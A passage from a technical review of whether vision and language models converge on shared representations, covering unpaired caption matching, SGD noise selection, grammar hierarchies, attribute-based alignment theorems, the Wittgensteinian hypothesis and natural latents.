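The encoder trained on good views beat the much larger Qwen3-8B by almost 17 percentage points on ImageNet-100, although their ranking errors were the same. However, only the rotation was fitted without image-caption pairs. The encoder's training used information from such pairs indirectly, because a captioning model had written most of the texts.

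The small next-token model failed in half of its runs, but next-token prediction doesn't necessarily prevent matching, since Qwen3-8B was also trained to predict tokens. Good views aren't essential on COCO, where the encoder trained on masked copies did about as well as Qwen3-8B.

A failed search doesn't show that two spaces lack a common structure either. In the search without pairs on the smaller Flickr collection, the encoder with good views ranked the correct caption first for 16.4% of images, with large differences between runs, while the other text encoders reached at most 0.3%. But with a rotation fitted on 30,000 pairs, the small next-token model reached 33.5% and CLIP's text encoder 48.9%, so a useful rotation existed for both models and the search without pairs failed to find it.

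### Do the successes come from restricted settings?

Koepke and colleagues objected in April 2026 that researchers had achieved unpaired matching only in restricted settings, such as class averages on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and that it doesn't scale to real collections of images and text. The later experiments partly answer this objection, since GeoWarP matches tens of thousands of individual photographs and captions without class labels. It also works when the images come from COCO and the captions from a different dataset, although the average error rises from 0.154 to 0.236.

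However, the captions in these tests describe photographs, and most text on the web doesn't, as Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. They also find that clusters match more consistently across modalities than close neighbours do, which agrees with Koepke and colleagues' main claim that vision and language models share coarse structure. Even the pooled encoders, with an error of 0.010, rank about 400 wrong captions above the right one.

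Researchers also cannot reliably tell in advance which models will match. CKA predicts success well, but computing it requires paired examples, which the method is meant to avoid. Yin and colleagues warn that the quantity GeoWarP optimises can be high even when the matches are wrong. They check a match by comparing it with those found for other pairs of encoders, and this detected failures on COCO.

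### Shared structure without a shared optimum

A successful match is strong evidence that two spaces share structure, because the search has no true pairs to overfit, but it doesn't show where that structure came from. GeoWarP also matched measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells, with an error of 0.089. Both measurements probably reflect cell type, and neither is the optimum of a training objective. Similarly, an image model and a text model could both separate animals from vehicles and food from furniture while solving different problems, and a few clusters at unequal distances would be enough to find a rough rotation.

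Nor does a failure to match rule out a shared optimum, as the Gaussian world shows.

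## What else could produce partial agreement?

Vision and language models could partly agree even if their objectives have different optima, or no unique optimum. Training might favour one of many equally good solutions, or images and text might have common structure that models learn under different objectives.

### Noise that selects a solution

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study networks whose loss leaves the representation largely undetermined. Their embedded deep linear network computes

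$$f(x)=M^O\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M^I x.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$. The invertible matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ stay fixed and stand for the rest of a larger network. Network A receives the input as $Z_Ax$ and network B as $Z_Bx$, where the invertible transformations $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ represent two modalities. Both networks have to predict the same labels, $y=V^*x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise.

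Replacing $W_i$ by $T^{-1}W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ by $W_{i+1}T$, for any invertible $T$, leaves the predictions unchanged but can stretch the representation between the two layers. Almost all pairs of optimal networks therefore have representations that differ by more than a rotation. Next-token prediction has a similar freedom.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples, removes this freedom. At an optimum the average gradient is zero, but the label noise means that single examples still push the weights around. To a first approximation, SGD with a small learning rate $\eta$ behaves as if it minimised

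$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Among solutions with equal loss, the second term favours those on which single examples push the least. Ziyin and Chuang prove that, as $\eta$ approaches zero, the favoured solutions for A and B match perfectly up to a rotation and a change of scale, for every pair of layers.

A two-layer example shows the selection at work. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with variance 1, and let the labels be the same two numbers plus noise of variance 1. Network A receives $(x_1,x_2)$ and network B receives $(4x_1,x_2)$. All the following solutions for B have the lowest possible loss:

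| Network B's hidden representation | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|
| $(4x_1,\;x_2)$ | 208 |
| $(x_1,\;x_2)$ | 152 |
| $(2x_1,\;x_2)$ | 125 |
| $(1.71x_1,\;1.71x_2)$ | 93 |

The penalty selects the last row. In network A it selects $(x_1,x_2)$, so the two layouts differ only in size, and B's layout no longer shows the fourfold stretch in its input.

Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments with deep linear networks confirm the perfect match. Evidence from nonlinear networks is less direct. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that its gradients grew when they first lowered the learning rate, as expected if the higher rate had been suppressing them. This suggests that the penalty also acts in ordinary networks, but not that it aligns their representations.

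If this mechanism were responsible for convergence, agreement should depend on training details unrelated to the task, such as weight decay. If weight decay replaced the gradient penalty in the example, it would select $(2x_1,x_2)$ for network B and $(x_1,x_2)$ for network A, and the two would no longer match. Training with infinitely small steps would also break the match, because the result would depend on the initial weights. A theorem about a unique optimum predicts no such differences, provided training reaches the optimum.

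The result relies heavily on linearity. The selected solution has the same representation in every layer, up to rotation and scale, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* objects that such a network is equivalent to one with a single layer. In real models, researchers have to search for the layers that match best. Most real networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With a ReLU, we can still rescale or reorder individual neurons without changing the predictions, but we can't apply an arbitrary $T$. Ziyin and colleagues prove that SGD then balances the gradients on the two sides of each neuron, which is much weaker than matching the geometry of two networks. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that in large ReLU networks, the selected representation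 instead depends on the initial weights. Ziyin and Chuang leave the nonlinear case open.

The match depends on both networks learning the same labels, which is an even bigger obstacle for the cross-modal case. Ziyin and Chuang show that transforming the labels breaks the match, although transforming the inputs doesn't. If network B had to predict twice the first label, its first hidden coordinate would double relative to the second. DINOv2 and a language model have entirely different targets, so although noise might select one solution for each, it can't make those solutions alike.

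Every solution in the table computes the same function, so this selection is not the preference for simple functions that Huh and colleagues proposed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) does start from simplicity and derives agreement between minimal solutions to hard tasks. It also notes that similar data, architectures or losses do not obviously explain why vision and text models match.

### A hierarchy behind the data

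*A theory of platonic representations in language models* attributes partial agreement to the data. The researchers built artificial languages from a grammar with four levels. Each sentence starts as one symbol, and at each level every symbol expands into two in one of four ways, until the sentence has 16 words. Two languages share the rules at the upper levels but have different rules and words at the lower ones. A sentence and its translation have the same upper levels.

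The optimal way to predict the next word in such a language is belief propagation, which infers the symbols level by level up to the top and then works back down. If each layer of a network carries out one of these steps, the first layers deal with one language's own words, the middle layers with the shared symbols, and the last layers with that language's words again. Agreement should therefore peak in the middle layers, but it shouldn't be perfect there because the network still needs the lower-level information to work back down.

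Small transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, whether one network learned both languages or two networks learned one each. Agreement increased with the number of levels the languages shared and with the amount of training data. According to the theory, more data increases agreement because networks learn the rules from the bottom up and reach the shared levels only with enough data. If photographs and captions shared upper levels in the same way, this could explain why better language models agree more with vision models.

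The layer where agreement peaks distinguishes this account from the theorem for next-token prediction, which guarantees a linear match at the last layer for models with the same targets. The GPT-2 models, which share a vocabulary, did agree most at the last layer. On this account, two models that share only abstract content should agree most in the middle layers.

The theory also led to a new prediction. Subtracting from each layer everything that a linear function of the previous layer can predict should leave mainly newly computed information, and this remainder should agree more across languages than the full representation does. The researchers confirmed this in most layers of the language models Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences with Romanian and Polish translations. Each model processed both the English sentences and their translations, so the test supports the hierarchy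 but not convergence between separate models.

The two languages' representations could have similar geometry without sharing a coordinate system. To test for a shared system, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read a shared symbol from one language's representations and applied it to the other's. The classifier transferred only if the training data included sentences that mixed the two languages, and halving the share of mixed phrases doubled the data needed. Without mixed sentences, more data made the geometries similar but hardly improved the transfer.

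Shared structure can also leave open which items correspond. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a small transformer to do arithmetic modulo 113 in two languages with no tokens in common. When the only task was addition, the model represented both languages' answers in nearly the same subspace, but a number's direction in one language was unrelated to its direction in the other, with an average cosine of 0.015. Addition alone can't determine which number is which, because doubling every number, for example, turns $3+4=7$ into $6+8=14$, which is still correct. There are 12,656 relabellings that preserve addition in this way. When the model also had to pick the larger of two numbers, only the true correspondence preserved both tasks, and the average cosine rose to 0.843.

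The account assumes shared upper levels and covers only networks that predict the next token. The researchers leave joint-embedding methods for future work, and nobody knows whether DINOv2's middle layers encode anything like the upper levels of a grammar.

### Objects and their attributes

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes a simpler common structure, a list of which attributes each object has. A dog might have "animal", "furry" and "four-legged", for example. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents an object approximately as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes. The paper writes this as

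$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta.$$

The vector $Z(X)$ has a 1 for each attribute the object has and a 0 for every other attribute, and it is the same for every model. Each model has its own attribute weights $M(X)$, its own table of directions $A$ and its own error $\eta$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

The paper's theorem concerns two objects with $k$ attributes each. It assumes that representations have unit length, that different attributes have nearly perpendicular directions and that the weights lie between $\phi/\sqrt k$ and $\Phi/\sqrt k$. Let $b$ be the largest change in the inner product that overlapping directions and errors can cause. The theorem has two parts, for any $\gamma>0$:

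1. If the objects have at least $\frac{2k}{\phi^2}\left(b+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$ attributes in common, their inner product is at least $b+\gamma$.
2. If their inner product is at least $b+\gamma$, they have at least $\frac{k\gamma}{\Phi^2}$ attributes in common.

Suppose every object has 20 attributes, all weights are equal ($\phi=\Phi=1$), $b=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.2$. Two objects then have an inner product of at least 0.3 in every model if they share eight or more attributes, and in no model if they share fewer than four. If they share four to seven, the inner product can reach 0.3 in some models but not in others.

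The researchers conclude that strong models share their local neighbourhoods but not necessarily their global geometry. The theorem supports a less precise claim, because it determines which objects lie above a threshold but not their order. If 500 objects share at least eight attributes with a dog, two models could choose entirely different sets of ten nearest neighbours from those 500. The theorem therefore fits the finding that agreement on ten neighbours falls as the collection grows. The guarantee is also demanding, because with equal weights its first part can apply only if $b$ is below 0.5. Otherwise, objects would need to share more attributes than they have.

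The tests covered 30 representations from language models, text encoders, image encoders and models trained on images with text. The researchers extracted attributes by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a list of 16,384. They computed the neighbour score on samples of 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO. With ten neighbours, the sparse features usually agreed more than the original representations did, especially across modalities, but with 100 neighbours they consistently agreed less. The researchers attribute the drop to the agreement being local, since 100 neighbours are a tenth of the sample.

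Subtracting each model's average vector raised agreement for every pair of models on COCO, so part of the mismatch between models is a simple offset. The researchers also tested whether errors come from limited data. If they do, they should shrink as a word becomes more frequent, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{frequency}}$. Agreement between language models and text encoders followed this pattern across common English words, even when the researchers used only words of one token or only one part of speech.

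The frequency result fits both this account and a shared optimum, because models that fall short of a common optimum would also make larger errors on rare inputs. The sparse features are more specific evidence for this account, because a shared optimum gives no particular reason why rewriting both representations as short lists of features should bring them closer.

The account assumes a shared list of attributes, even though captions leave many of them out. The researchers themselves allowed 128 active features for image models but only 32 for text models. Objects also don't come with a given list of attributes, and the theory doesn't explain why separate models would divide the world into the same ones, or how training on crops or next tokens would lead to that division.

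### Text by people who see

People write captions while looking at photographs, and much other text describes things its writers have seen. Words such as "dog" and "wolf" group things partly by how they look. A language model could therefore learn visual categories without processing any images. In Huh and colleagues' colour experiment, language models arranged colour words roughly as human colour perception does, which fits this explanation.

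If human description were the main cause, agreement should be strongest for distinctions that people see and put into words. It should be weaker for visible details that they rarely mention, such as an animal's exact pose, and for differences in wording that don't correspond to anything in the picture. The original shared-optimum argument predicts agreement on everything the common objective determines, whether or not people have a word for it.

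Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, give language an even larger role. They propose that the representations of all modalities converge towards the structure of language. The name refers to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that the limits of his language were the limits of his world. The study compared 29 language models, 22 vision models and seven models of point clouds, which are three-dimensional scans of objects. Language models agreed most among themselves:

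| Models | Mean CKA within the modality | Mean neighbour score within the modality |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.904 | 0.562 |
| Vision | 0.857 | 0.502 |
| Point clouds | 0.440 | 0.248 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the high agreement among language models as a sign that these models are already close to the common endpoint. But all 29 language models learned by next-token prediction, and ten belong to the Qwen2.5 family, while the vision models include classifiers, masked autoencoders, DINO models and CLIP models. Since the training objective affects similarity among vision models, the comparison can't show that language itself produces the closer agreement. CKA also tends to be higher for wider models, and the largest language models are very wide.

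The main evidence for a direction of convergence comes from a measure called cycle-kNN. It takes an item's ten nearest neighbours in one space, finds the nearest neighbours of those ten in the other space, and checks whether the original item is among them. The result can depend on which space comes first. On 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, the check succeeded for 57.7% of items when the first step used the language model and for 56.6% when it used the vision model. Starting with language did better for 530 of the 638 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision moves towards language more than language moves towards vision.

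This conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure compares two finished models and doesn't track changes in either. To prove that the measure can be asymmetric, Zhang and colleagues placed six items on two lines. With two neighbours per item, the check succeeded for five items when the lines were compared in one order and for three in the other, although neither arrangement changed.

In synthetic tests, Zhang and colleagues created matching sets of points and added more noise to one of them, which was enough to produce the asymmetry. They attribute it to a difference in density, but shrinking a whole space would leave every nearest neighbour unchanged, so the noise probably matters more. Visual details that captions omit could act as such noise in a vision model. Those details, rather than an attraction towards language, would then explain the gap of about one percentage point.

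An attractor should also have a stronger effect on better models, or at least some visible effect as models improve. The gap showed no trend with model size, from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but it doesn't support the idea that vision models approach language as they grow. Zhang and colleagues did not track any model during training. A second asymmetric measure, based on CKA, agreed with the first for vision and language but gave the opposite direction for point clouds and vision. They caution that this measure also depends on the models' widths.

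The more modest idea, that people's descriptions transfer visual categories into text, survives these objections. It explains why text contains information about appearance, but not why a model trained on image crops and a model trained on text should represent that information with a similar geometry. It is also hard to derive distinctive predictions from this idea, because agreement based on a common hierarchy or a common list of attributes would weaken at much the same points as human description does.

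### Variables that several parts of the world reveal

Some features of the world are so redundant that very different models might all need them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its hidden variables are a function of another agent's. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, both predict a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice explains them with a hidden variable $\Lambda_A$ and Bob with $\Lambda_B$. The theorem uses three conditions:

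- **Agreement on observations:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- **Mediation:** once we know an agent's hidden variable, $X_1$ contains no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to determine the hidden variable, and so is $X_2$.

A variable that satisfies the last two conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. We can estimate it accurately from a small region of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region barely helps us predict those in a distant region.

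Suppose that both agents meet the first two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when $\Lambda_A$ also meets the redundancy condition. The proof of the first direction is short. By redundancy, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda_A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Given $\Lambda_B$, the observations are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both always equal $\Lambda_A$, and two equal quantities can be independent only if they are constant, so $\Lambda_A$ has only one possible value once we know $\Lambda_B$. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable is a function of each only if each observation determines it.

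The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The first batch shows whether heads or tails are in the majority, and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

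Many scenes contain variables of this kind. Two crops of a photograph may both show that it depicts a dog, and so may two sentences from one description. An image model and a text model could both benefit from such a variable even though their objectives differ. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity would often use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain how observations are connected. They present this as an intuition and don't prove that trained networks behave this way.

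The account predicts agreement on features that are repeated in many places, such as the kind of scene, and less agreement on details that appear only once. But a natural latent needn't exist. In the four-state world of dogs, wolves, cars and trucks, the two members of a pair came from different clusters 10% of the time. Knowing one member therefore leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other's cluster, out of a maximum of 1 bit, so even the contrast between animals and vehicles would be only a rough natural latent.

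The theorem also doesn't avoid the main difficulty of the shared-optimum argument, because it requires both models to have the same predictive distribution over the same observations. An image model that compares crops and a language model that predicts tokens don't meet this requirement. The natural latent for two crops might be the dog and the lighting, and for two sentences the dog and the author's style. Both latents include the dog, but the theorem doesn't relate them because they explain different observations.

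Even if both models used the same natural latent, the theorem would guarantee only that each model's representation of it could be computed from the other's. Nearest neighbours could still differ between the two representations, as they can between $z$ and $z^3$.
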